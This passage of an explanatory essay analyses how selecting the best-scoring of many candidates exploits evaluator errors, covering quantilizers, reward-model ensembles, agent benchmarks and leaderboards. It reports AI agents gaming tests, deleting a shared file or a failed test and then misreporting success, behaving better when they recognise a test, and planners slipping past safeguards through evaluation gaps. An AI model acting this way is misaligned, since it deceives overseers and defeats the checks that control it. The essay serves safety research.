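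Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it can make an action at most n times as likely. But this limit rises with every added candidate, while a quantilizer's stays at 1/q. For the same limit, a quantilizer also selects better-scoring actions on average. A random pick from the top 1% averages the 99.5th percentile, while the best of 100 averages about the 99th.

The next table shows several rules applied to the depot, with its generator as the trusted distribution. The last column assumes that the generator never proposes Quarry Lane.

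| Rule | Average true saving with the faulty map | Average true saving without Quarry Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 routes | −19.8 min | 12.3 min |
| Random pick from the top 0.1% of 10,000 | −4.3 min | 10.8 min |
| Random pick from the top 1% of 10,000 | 7.2 min | 8.5 min |
| Random pick from the top 10% of 10,000 | 5.5 min | 5.6 min |
| Best of 85 routes | 6.7 min | 7.8 min |

The lane delays the driver by 20 minutes but appears in only one route in 2,000, so a random route loses 0.01 minutes to it on average. With q = 1%, the guaranteed limit on the average loss is one minute. The actual loss reaches that limit because every route over the lane scores in the top 1%. When there is no faulty entry, this protection adds 3.8 minutes. The top-1% rule also does slightly better than the best fixed n without using any information about errors, so a rule that beats the best fixed n by a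 small margin has not necessarily identified any errors.

The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. If a rare route led to a fatal accident instead of a barrier, a hundredfold increase in its probability would be unacceptable. Repeated choices also weaken the limit, as in guided search. Ten steps with q = 1/2 can make a particular plan about 1,000 times as likely.

Sriraman and Block analyse a practical quantilizer for language models, which draws n answers and picks at random from the top fraction q of them. In their guarantee for best-of-n, the possible loss from misranked answers grows in proportion to n. For the quantilizer, it grows in proportion to 1/q instead, so drawing more answers doesn't increase it. They expect best-of-n to remain more popular when users don't need this property, since q needs tuning just as n does. The proof doesn't show how much a quantilizer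 would help with real reward models.

### Groups of reward models

Developers can also score each candidate with several reward models and choose the winner by the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of reward models in an experiment modelled on that of Gao and colleagues. Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement almost eliminated the decline in best-of-n performance, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

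*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested the limits of this protection. Groups of reward models worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, than when they differed only in the later training on human preferences. Both kinds of group did better than a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because the members sometimes made the same errors.

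If k reward models each have errors with variance E, and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

E × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

The depot's traffic predictions have an error variance of 9. Averaging five independent evaluators would reduce the variance to 1.8, and the best of 10,000 ordinary routes would then save 14.6 minutes instead of 12.3. If the evaluators' errors had a correlation of one half, five evaluators would reduce the variance only to 5.4, and no number of them could reduce it below 4.5. With five, the best route would save 13.3 minutes. If all five used the same council map, they would all approve Quarry Lane.

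Taking the lowest score has the same weakness. Suppose each of five reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a bad answer. If their mistakes are independent, all five overrate it in 1 case in 100,000, but if they always make the same mistake, all five overrate it in 1 case in 10.

Newer results suggest that reward models from different developers can share a weakness. Gui and colleagues found six reward models, from five families, that failed, all on the same programming task. A group of those six would probably have failed too.

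The average is usually a more accurate evaluator at every rank, so an improvement from averaging isn't specific evidence of errors at the top. The hacking that remains is more informative, because averaging removes the errors that come from chance differences in training, which produce the ordinary optimizer's curse. The errors that survive are systematic, like the faulty map entry, and a wide search can still find them.

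### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block tested the role of atypical answers directly, with a method they call caution.

1. They take the list of numbers that the reward model computes partway through processing an answer.
2. They train a small network to predict these numbers, using answers that the generator gives to a set of training questions. This requires no information about which answers are correct.
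3. For each new candidate, they measure the network's prediction error, which tends to be small for familiar kinds of answer and large for unfamiliar ones.
4. They subtract a multiple of this error from the candidate's score and choose the candidate with the highest result.

Llama 3.2 3B generated up to 512 answers to each question in three question sets, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored them. The small network was trained only on school mathematics questions like those in the first set. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

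| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On school mathematics, the combined rule scored 3.3 points above the best result the reward model alone achieved with any number of candidates, so a smaller search could not have produced this gain. The penalty didn't entirely prevent a decline, and accuracy at 512 candidates was 1.5 points below its peak.

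Yu and colleagues also ran a control in which the small network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal numbers. The penalty's weight ranges from zero (reward model only) to one (penalty only).

| Weight on the penalty | Caution: peak → n = 512 | Random-network control: peak → n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% → 71.2% | 78.9% → 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% → 76.0% | 78.5% → 72.1% |
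| 0.8 | 82.1% → 81.0% | 78.1% → 74.9% |
| 1 | 81.3% → 79.8% | 77.0% → 72.9% |

Up to a weight of 0.8, the control behaves like weaker selection, reducing the damage in the widest search but slightly lowering the peak. Caution reduces the damage and also raises the peak. In another test, larger networks predicted the reward model's numbers about twice as accurately, but the accuracy of the chosen answers in the widest search was lower, at 78% to 80% instead of 81% to 82%. Yu and colleagues explain that these networks also predicted unfamiliar answers too well, so the penalty no longer singled out those answers.

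In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 fell to 996th after the penalty. It was long and methodical, but it got the arithmetic problem wrong and left out the marker that the instructions required before the final number. A short, correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first.

These results leave some doubt about how the penalty works. If it measured only the reliability of a score, it would not favour correct answers when used alone. Yet it did nearly as well alone as in combination on school mathematics, and better alone on the other two sets. Familiar answers must have been correct more often, perhaps partly because they followed the required format. On the varied reasoning tasks, the reward model was so misleading in a wide search that almost any rule that ignored it would have helped.

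Yu and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified case in which the reward model gives weight to features that never varied in its training data and don't affect true value. All quantities in this case are normally distributed, so considering more candidates never makes the chosen answer worse. But if the irrelevant features affect the scores as much as true value does, best-of-n achieves only 71% of the gain that a perfect evaluator would. With a suitable penalty, the shortfall from the perfect evaluator's gain stays below a fixed amount however many candidates there are.

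The school mathematics experiment is the best evidence from these selection rules that unfamiliar answers with inflated scores cause part of the decline, because caution did better than best-of-n at its peak and the control did not. It used one small generator and one reward model, so it can't establish how often this is the cause. The results for soft selection, caps and linear weights fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the high-scoring wrong answers were ordinary.

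## Observation: selection among many attempts in working AI systems

Developers of AI systems rarely vary the number of attempts while holding everything else fixed. When a system keeps the best-scoring of many attempts, a bad result can therefore have several causes. The system may have made enough attempts to find a rare flaw in the scoring, or earlier training on similar scores may have made that flaw easy to find. Some attempts may have been copied from others. Or the model may cheat so often that a single attempt would have ended the same way.

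### Agents that keep the best validation score

MLE-bench tests AI agents on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent writes a program to train a model, scores the model on validation data (examples kept out of training), and uses the score to decide what to try next. It finally submits the solution with the best validation score, and MLE-bench scores that solution on hidden test data to determine whether it would have won a medal.

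*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) treats such agents as searches over candidate solutions. Combining a better search strategy with better ways of modifying candidates raised the medal rate on a smaller version of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%. Toledo and colleagues also tried choosing the final solution by its test score, which no real competitor could do. This raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to a follow-up paper, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026).

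That difference is the regret from choosing by validation score. It shows that this method often led to the wrong candidate, but not that the agent would have done better with fewer candidates. It also overstates what a better evaluator could achieve, because choosing by test score partly selects for luck in the test data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues list several reasons why the validation scores were misleading. Agents reported their own scores and sometimes gamed them. Bugs inflated other scores, and random differences in how the data were split let weak solutions win by luck. The agents also used the same validation data to guide the search and to choose the final solution.

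This last practice can do more damage than ordinary selection because an agent can learn from the scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes how an agent could unintentionally tune its models to the particular examples in the validation set. Suppose the task is to answer yes or no, with both answers equally common, and the validation set has 1,000 examples. If an agent submits 100 sets of random guesses, the best will score about 54%, which is the ordinary optimizer's curse. If it instead reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100 sets, the vote will score about 60%, but both methods will be right only half the time on new data.

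AIRA2 guards against this by splitting the labelled data once and using the same split for every candidate. Agents train on 80%, the program scores candidates on another 10% during the search, and it uses the last 10% only to pick the final solution. The agents see the search scores but never the labels used to compute them. On 30 competitions, AIRA2's average position was better than 81.5% of the leaderboard after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours, while the best earlier agent reached 72.7%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude from tests that removed one component at a time that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, had caused the overfitting reported in earlier work.

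In this system, a longer search kept helping once the scoring was consistent, although the winners' scores were presumably still a little too high. The gain from the extra 48 hours is small, and an average over 30 competitions could hide a decline in a few of them. Later candidates also build on earlier ones, so the gain doesn't come only from having more candidates.

### Many private models and one published score

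A company can also do best-of-n by hand, by testing several versions of a model and publishing the winner. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors see two anonymous answers and vote on which is better. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unpublished versions there. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 private versions then published one that ranked second.

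In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. Elsewhere, the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected the 100-point figure, saying it depended on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. Arena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

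The 50-point and 11-point estimates measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, points out that versions of a model can differ in true quality as well as in luck with the voters, and that helping developers find the better version is part of a leaderboard's job. The best of 20 normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points in the scores. Arena's simulation used identical models, so its 11 points are all error and imply a standard deviation of about 5. If both figures were right, the reliability of the scores would be 1 − 5²/27², or about 97%, and nearly all of the 50 points would be real improvement by the voters' standard.

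Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Arena correctly replied that this gap was within the expected error. With margins of error of about 20 points on each score, identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But where many models have similar scores, even an error of that size can move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that could come from luck, a real difference or both.

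If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, Arena plans to mark the score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. This uses one score to choose a version and another to forecast its performance, which removes the bias due to luck but not systematic error. If one version wins because visitors like its cheerful tone, new visitors will probably like that tone too, whether or not its answers are more useful.

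Private testing also gives a company more data to train on. When Singh and colleagues tested three versions instead of one, the share of users' prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they replaced 70% of a model's training data with Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers. Even so, a company that tests many versions gets both more chances at a lucky score and more training data, and its leaderboard position doesn't show how much each contributed. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

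### Forecasting what a small test would miss

A test of 1,000 requests is unlikely to reveal a failure that affects one request in 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from each test request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the request produces the unwanted behaviour. A request with a probability of 0.5% will usually look safe when tried once, but that probability still helps predict what would happen across a larger set of requests.

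Their method has four steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request, either by sampling many responses or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that reach it.
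4. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as one request in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. Under this assumption, −ln p for the most dangerous request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The next table shows an example in which it halves each time.

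| Requests | −ln p for the most dangerous request | Chance that this request produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

A developer who tried each of 1,000 requests once would probably see nothing wrong, but the line predicts that 100,000 requests will include one that succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

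Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average.

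A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The simpler method does worse because it relies mostly on typical requests, which contain little information about the most dangerous ones.

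The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n requests once,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which is the formula for the arrival of a rare kind of plan, but with a different probability for each request. This chance can be high even when every individual probability is low. Forecasts from 1,000 requests had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

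The forecasts estimate how often a behaviour will appear, not whether a planner that selects by score will choose it. They also assume that later requests resemble the tested ones, and they require someone to define the behaviour in advance. A separate rare kind, like the routes over Quarry Lane, is a harder problem. If none of the test requests belongs to it, the ten highest scores contain no trace of it, and extending the line will not reveal it.

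### How often models cheat on a single attempt

Some failures are common enough to observe directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions also allowed agents to stop and report the problem.

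In one experiment, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16, and the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before any agent could see a teammate's work, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. At that rate, the chance of at least one cheat would be 55% among two independent attempts and 79% among four. A program that kept whichever attempt passed the most tests would choose a cheat whenever there was one, because no honest attempt could match its score. Choosing between just two attempts is therefore enough to make a forbidden plan the likely winner here, mainly because the model cheated so often to begin with.

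This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is only partly true, because agents cheat more on some problems than on others. If agents always cheated on a third of the problems and never on the rest, the average rate would also be 33%, but ten attempts at one problem would be no more likely to include cheating than a single attempt. Vaid's results do vary between problems. In a later experiment with large networks of agents, cheating was common on one problem, but on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

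The rate of cheating also depends on what the agents are told about the selection. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone without the sentence about acceptance. To isolate the effect of that sentence, Vaid added it to the instructions of lone agents, and 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of agents in teams, 4 of 68 cheated. A developer who tells a model how a program will select its work may therefore change the work, and the observed result will combine that change with the effect of selection.

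Shared information had a still larger effect. After the first round, each agent could read its teammates' code and see whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even though the record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it there cheated as well. When agents share their work, one rare cheat can therefore become the usual approach, and there are then far fewer independent attempts than agents.

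Breadth can still matter when agents share nothing. On a problem where the record was empty, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated. Vaid describes this rate as near zero, but 256 independent attempts at a rate of 2 in 159 would include at least one cheat 96% of the time. (Two cases are too few to pin down the rate, so the true figure could be well below that.)

Most of these experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, so the effect of sharing also depends on the model.

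### Newer models and lower rates

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less often than other developers' models. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

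The next table gives the rates for six models and what each would imply for a wider search if attempts were independent. The Claude Fable 5.2 figure comes from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, and the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure comes from Faisal.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in 10 attempts | At least one cheat in 100 attempts | Attempts needed to make a cheat more likely than not |
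|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 87 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% | 67% | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | Over 99.9% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% | Practically 100% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99.9% | Practically 100% | 1 |

If the rate of cheating is ten times lower, a search needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same chance of a cheat. This is a large improvement for someone who runs an agent once or a few times, but it gives less protection to a company that runs hundreds of attempts at each task and keeps the best. Whether a cheat is then selected depends on its score, and on a task like Vaid's, a cheat is selected whenever one appears.

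An average over scenarios can also hide which ones carry the risk. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. Four attempts at that scenario would be more likely than not to include a cheat, while even a very large number of attempts at the other 24 would include none.

One model's measured cheating rate can vary greatly between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view, but its rate was 4.1% in the Gray Swan test, according to InternetUA, and about 30% on an unfinished benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). In older tests, rates also varied between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports rates from 0% to 13.9% for 13 models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested tried to cheat and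 that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates on AISI's hacking exercises from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. On one task designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same statement made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days on this one task, as tentative. If the effect is general, a low rate in a safety test would understate how often the model cheats in use, and so overstate how wide a search could safely be.

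Records of ordinary use avoid this problem, though they measure a somewhat different behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then said the conversion was complete. These sessions were not chosen from many attempts by score, so they give a baseline rate for the behaviour without such selection.

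A developer who keeps every attempt could measure the effect of selection. If 1% of all attempts at a set of tasks involve cheating but 30% of the winning attempts do, selection has made cheating 30 times as common, regardless of how training produced the original 1%. The attempts would have to run without access to one another's work, so that sharing doesn't distort the comparison.

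## Argument: whether the effect leads a general planner to ways around its safeguards

Most of the failures in the last section led to a wrong answer or an unfair ranking. General planners, which would work on many kinds of real-world task, raise a more serious worry. A thorough search might choose plans that get past their safeguards, even if no part of the program has that as a goal. A safeguard here is any check, penalty or limit meant to rule out harmful plans, such as a filter on proposed actions or a requirement for human approval.

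The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A capable planner compares a very large number of plans.
2. Its safeguards act through checks and penalties that have evaluation gaps.
3. Some of the plans it compares fall into those gaps.
4. Some of these plans score higher than any permitted plan in the search, because they avoid the cost of complying with the safeguard.
5. The planner therefore tends to choose one of them, and a more thorough search makes this more likely.

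If the premises hold in a particular search, the planner will choose a forbidden plan because it scores highest. All four premises hold for Quarry Lane, and the same thing happened in a simulator when the robot arm's unsafe movements were missed. People disagree about how often the premises would all hold at once for a general planner.

### Goodhart's Curse and edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term Goodhart's Curse for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that an AI optimizing an imperfect measure of human values will tend to choose options that the measure rates too highly. The entry compares the AI to a genie that finds a loophole in a wish. The AI needs no ill will to do this, because very high scores are unusually likely to be errors. A more powerful AI searches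 a larger space, so it can find smaller loopholes.

The entry gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate is one of the bad five about 90% of the time.

Arbital also acknowledges that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. Thomas and Kwa offered their theorems about light and heavy tails as progress on this question, and applied them to a proposal for using untrusted AI to produce safety research. In their model, someone draws random documents 10,000 bits long and keeps one that people rate very highly. If the errors in the ratings are heavy-tailed, their theorem implies that the chosen document could be no better than a random one.

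The theorem assumes that rating errors are independent of quality. A commenter objected that a document written skilfully enough to mislead its readers would break the usual link between rating and quality, so the error would not resemble random noise. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to the case that worries people most, where the chosen document could be worse than a random one.

*Edge instantiation*, from the same body of work, explains why the top-scoring plan might be strange as well as overrated. Suppose someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, expecting it to pour in four buckets of water and stop. If the score rises with the amount of water, flooding the workplace scores higher. If the designers instead give full marks to any outcome with at least four buckets in the cauldron, pouring four buckets might succeed 99.9% of the time, while refilling the cauldron repeatedly, in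 case something goes wrong, might succeed 99.99% of the time, so a planner that maximizes the chance of full marks still chooses the extreme plan.

The entry also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push any unconstrained features to extreme values. If the depot's score counts only minutes, the fastest route will score best, even if it saves only a second and causes far more tyre wear. A safety margin that the score leaves out would be lost in the same way.

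These thought experiments show that a reasonable-sounding score can have an unwanted maximum, but they don't show how close a real planner would get to it. The entry presents its claim about advanced AI as a hypothesis.

### Whether safeguards have gaps

*Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when designers find a gap and ban the plan that exploits it, the fix often fails, because the next-best plan tends to be a close variant that keeps the same advantage and falls just outside the ban. Companies sometimes respond to a new law this way, replacing an outlawed practice with one that is barely legal.

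The argument depends on three conditions. The search must still favour whatever made the banned plan attractive, the task must allow too many variants for anyone to list, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square works like the centre. Chess has too many positions to check this way, but it fails the third condition because a program can recognise checkmate exactly.

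Formal proofs resemble chess in this respect. A proof checker verifies every step, so searching through a billion attempted proofs is no more dangerous than searching through ten, provided that the checker has no bugs. Premise 2 then fails as far as the proof's validity is concerned. But the statement proved can still leave something out. The depot could prove that a route uses no road marked as closed on its map, and the driver would still meet the barrier on Quarry Lane. Proofs therefore protect a planner better when the requirement is mathematical than when it depends on a description of the outside world.

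Some safeguards don't score plans. Wahi notes that an agent with no access to stored answers cannot copy them, however high copying would score. Limits on access can also have faults, but they don't depend on an evaluator recognising every bad plan. The argument is strongest against safeguards that evaluate plans in an open-ended setting, where even an accurate evaluator may have blind spots.

### Whether avoiding a safeguard raises the score

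A gap affects the choice only if some plans in it score well. As in the example of the missing rest break, even a modest saving can give rule-breaking plans a large share of the top scores when the scores have a light tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes a general version of this argument, mainly about training. It argues that control mechanisms that restrict an AI system's autonomy remove some high-scoring actions, so strong optimization favours resistance to those mechanisms. It concludes that developers need a principled limit on how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI.

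The first step is sound for restrictions that exclude high-scoring plans, but many safeguards exclude only plans that would not have been chosen anyway. If a planner's best permitted plan is also its best plan overall, it gains nothing by breaking the safeguard.

Maier and colleagues also argue that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because real errors are unlikely to satisfy the narrow conditions for a better outcome and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This is harder to accept, because not knowing where the breaking point lies is a good reason for caution but not evidence that it is near. In the largest experiments with reward models, accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising at 8,192 candidates.

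A wider search also finds better permitted plans. If the task has a highest possible score, permitted plans may reach it too. Suppose one candidate in 100 is a permitted plan with the highest score, and one in 10,000 is a forbidden plan with the same score. A planner that breaks ties at random will choose a forbidden plan about 1% of the time, no matter how wide the search becomes.

*Edge instantiation* raises two problems for this defence. The first is that, in the cauldron example, the planner maximizes the probability of full marks, and it can always find a plan with a slightly higher probability. The second is that ties may not break at random. If a planner accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, and the component that suggests plans minimizes its own use of disk space, that component may consistently suggest an extreme plan that takes little space to store. A limit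 on the final score therefore doesn't limit optimization elsewhere in the program.

### What sampling can reach

Best-of-n can return only plans that its generator produces. If the generator produces a plan once in a million tries, finding it takes about a million draws on average. Researchers often measure a plan's rarity in bits, where each extra bit halves the plan's probability and doubles the average number of draws needed. One in a million is about 20 bits, and one in a trillion is about 40.

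A language model usually gives every possible text some probability above zero, so hardly anything is strictly impossible for it. As Wahi explains, it is more useful to ask whether a behaviour is common enough to appear in the number of samples someone can draw. Designers can therefore add a second defence, in case the evaluator has a gap, by using a generator whose typical plans respect the safeguard.

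The protection weakens as the planner considers more candidates over its working life. Suppose that one plan in a billion falls into a gap in the safeguards, and that such a plan is chosen whenever it appears. A planner that compares 1,000 candidates per job then has a one in a million chance of choosing a forbidden plan each time. Over a million jobs, the chance of choosing at least one is 63%. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how serious a single failure would be.

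Wahi works through a small example with two evaluators and a generator that has five possible outputs. One evaluator gives its highest score to a poor output that appears once in 200 tries, and the other to the worst output, which appears half the time. The probabilities and scores determine the exact average true values of the best-of-n winner.

| Candidates | Evaluator that overrates a rare output | Evaluator that overrates a common output |
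|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | Practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | Practically 0 |

With the first evaluator, the generator's good tendencies make a search of eight candidates very useful, and the error matters only later. With the second, selection does harm immediately. Wahi also tried a more restricted optimization that could shift the probabilities only along one line and by a limited amount. At its limit, it achieved 0.60 with the first evaluator but only 0.04 with the second. Keeping a planner close to its usual behaviour helps when the gaps are far from that behaviour, but not when they are nearby.

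### Guided search and generators that model the evaluator

The figure of a million draws applies to a search that samples whole plans independently. A guided search can reach the same plan much sooner if the scores of unfinished plans lead towards it. Suppose a plan consists of 20 choices, each with two options, and only one of the million or so combinations falls into a gap. The search picks options at random and keeps a group of choices once the score shows the whole group is right.

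| The score rises when the search gets | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| All 20 choices right | 1,048,576 |
| Each group of 10 right | 2,048 |
| Each group of 5 right | 128 |
| Each single choice right | 40 |

The same plan is 20 bits away from the generator in every row, but the rows differ in how much the score reflects partial progress towards it. If a plan gains nothing until every part is in place, a guided search has no advantage over independent sampling. But if each part saves a little time or avoids a little of the penalty, the search can assemble the plan piece by piece. A plan's rarity among random samples is therefore a reliable safety margin only against independent sampling.

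By optimizing directly for the Starling reward model's score, Kwa and colleagues built a sequence more than 1,900 bits away from the generator, far further than sampling could reach. They tested a reward model and not a safeguard, so the result doesn't show that a planner with the same guidance would break a rule.

A generator can also shorten the search if it has learned what its evaluator rewards. If this raises the probability of a high-scoring forbidden plan from one in a million to one in a hundred, the generator has supplied about 13 of the 20 bits, and a search of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one such plan. In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated far more often when told that passing the visible tests was enough, which is some evidence that knowledge of the evaluator matters.

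The noise model assumes that plans' errors are independent, so finding one overrated plan doesn't help to find another. That assumption fails in both cases. A guided search uses high scores to decide where to look next, so if those scores contain systematic errors, it moves towards more of them. A generator that models its evaluator can propose overrated plans from the start. The theorems for independent errors then don't apply, even if the errors in a sample of ordinary plans appeared to have light tails.

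*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, discusses when one AI system is likely to exploit another that helps to train or check it. Exploitation is more likely if the main system optimizes directly for the helper's output or has become aware of its own situation, and less likely if its goal has little to do with what the helper reports. The main system's abilities and computing resources also matter. By this reasoning, a safety check whose result never enters the score is harder for guided search to exploit than a penalty that the planner uses at every step. Best-of-n can still select a plan with a violation that the check misses, but the check's result does not steer the search towards such plans.

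### Evaluators that improve along with the planner

A developer who builds a stronger planner can usually build a stronger evaluator too. Supporters of this approach doubt that a planning model would learn to handle new and complex plans while a supervising model trained with similar methods would not. If exploits appear early and people can recognise them, the developer can also add them to the evaluator's training data before a wider search makes them common.

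The evaluator has to improve as fast as the search widens to keep the risk from rising. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans and one plan in a million falls into a gap, so the chance that a search includes such a plan is 0.01%. Suppose also that the search becomes ten times wider in each of the next four generations. If each new evaluator halves the share of plans that fall into gaps, the chance rises to about 6%. It stays at 0.01% only if each new evaluator makes that share ten times smaller. These figures assume independent sampling, and guided search would require faster improvement.

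More knowledge also doesn't correct a mistake in what the evaluator is trying to measure. Arbital describes an AI whose designers define human values as whatever human brains most strongly want. At first, the AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's objections as evidence about what they value and avoids risky actions. Later, it learns enough to conclude that the definition calls for giving everyone heroin. Learning more has removed its uncertainty about the target, which had protected people from the bad definition, so the AI no longer has a reason to learn from their objections.

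Making the AI permanently uncertain would not clearly solve this. If no evidence can reduce the uncertainty, the AI again has no reason to learn from objections. If the uncertainty makes it cautious enough to avoid every mistake, it may never act. Its developers will then be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that look safe, and any flaw in how they define those cases is another gap in its safeguards.

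### Turner's objection

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts much of this reasoning but thinks it applies only to certain designs. Turner's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) criticises proposals in which one component searches for the plan that another component grades highest. Turner considers such designs hopeless, and later estimated a chance of about 95% that developers will fail to build a grader secure against an equally intelligent planner. But Turner denies that a capable agent has to search in this way.

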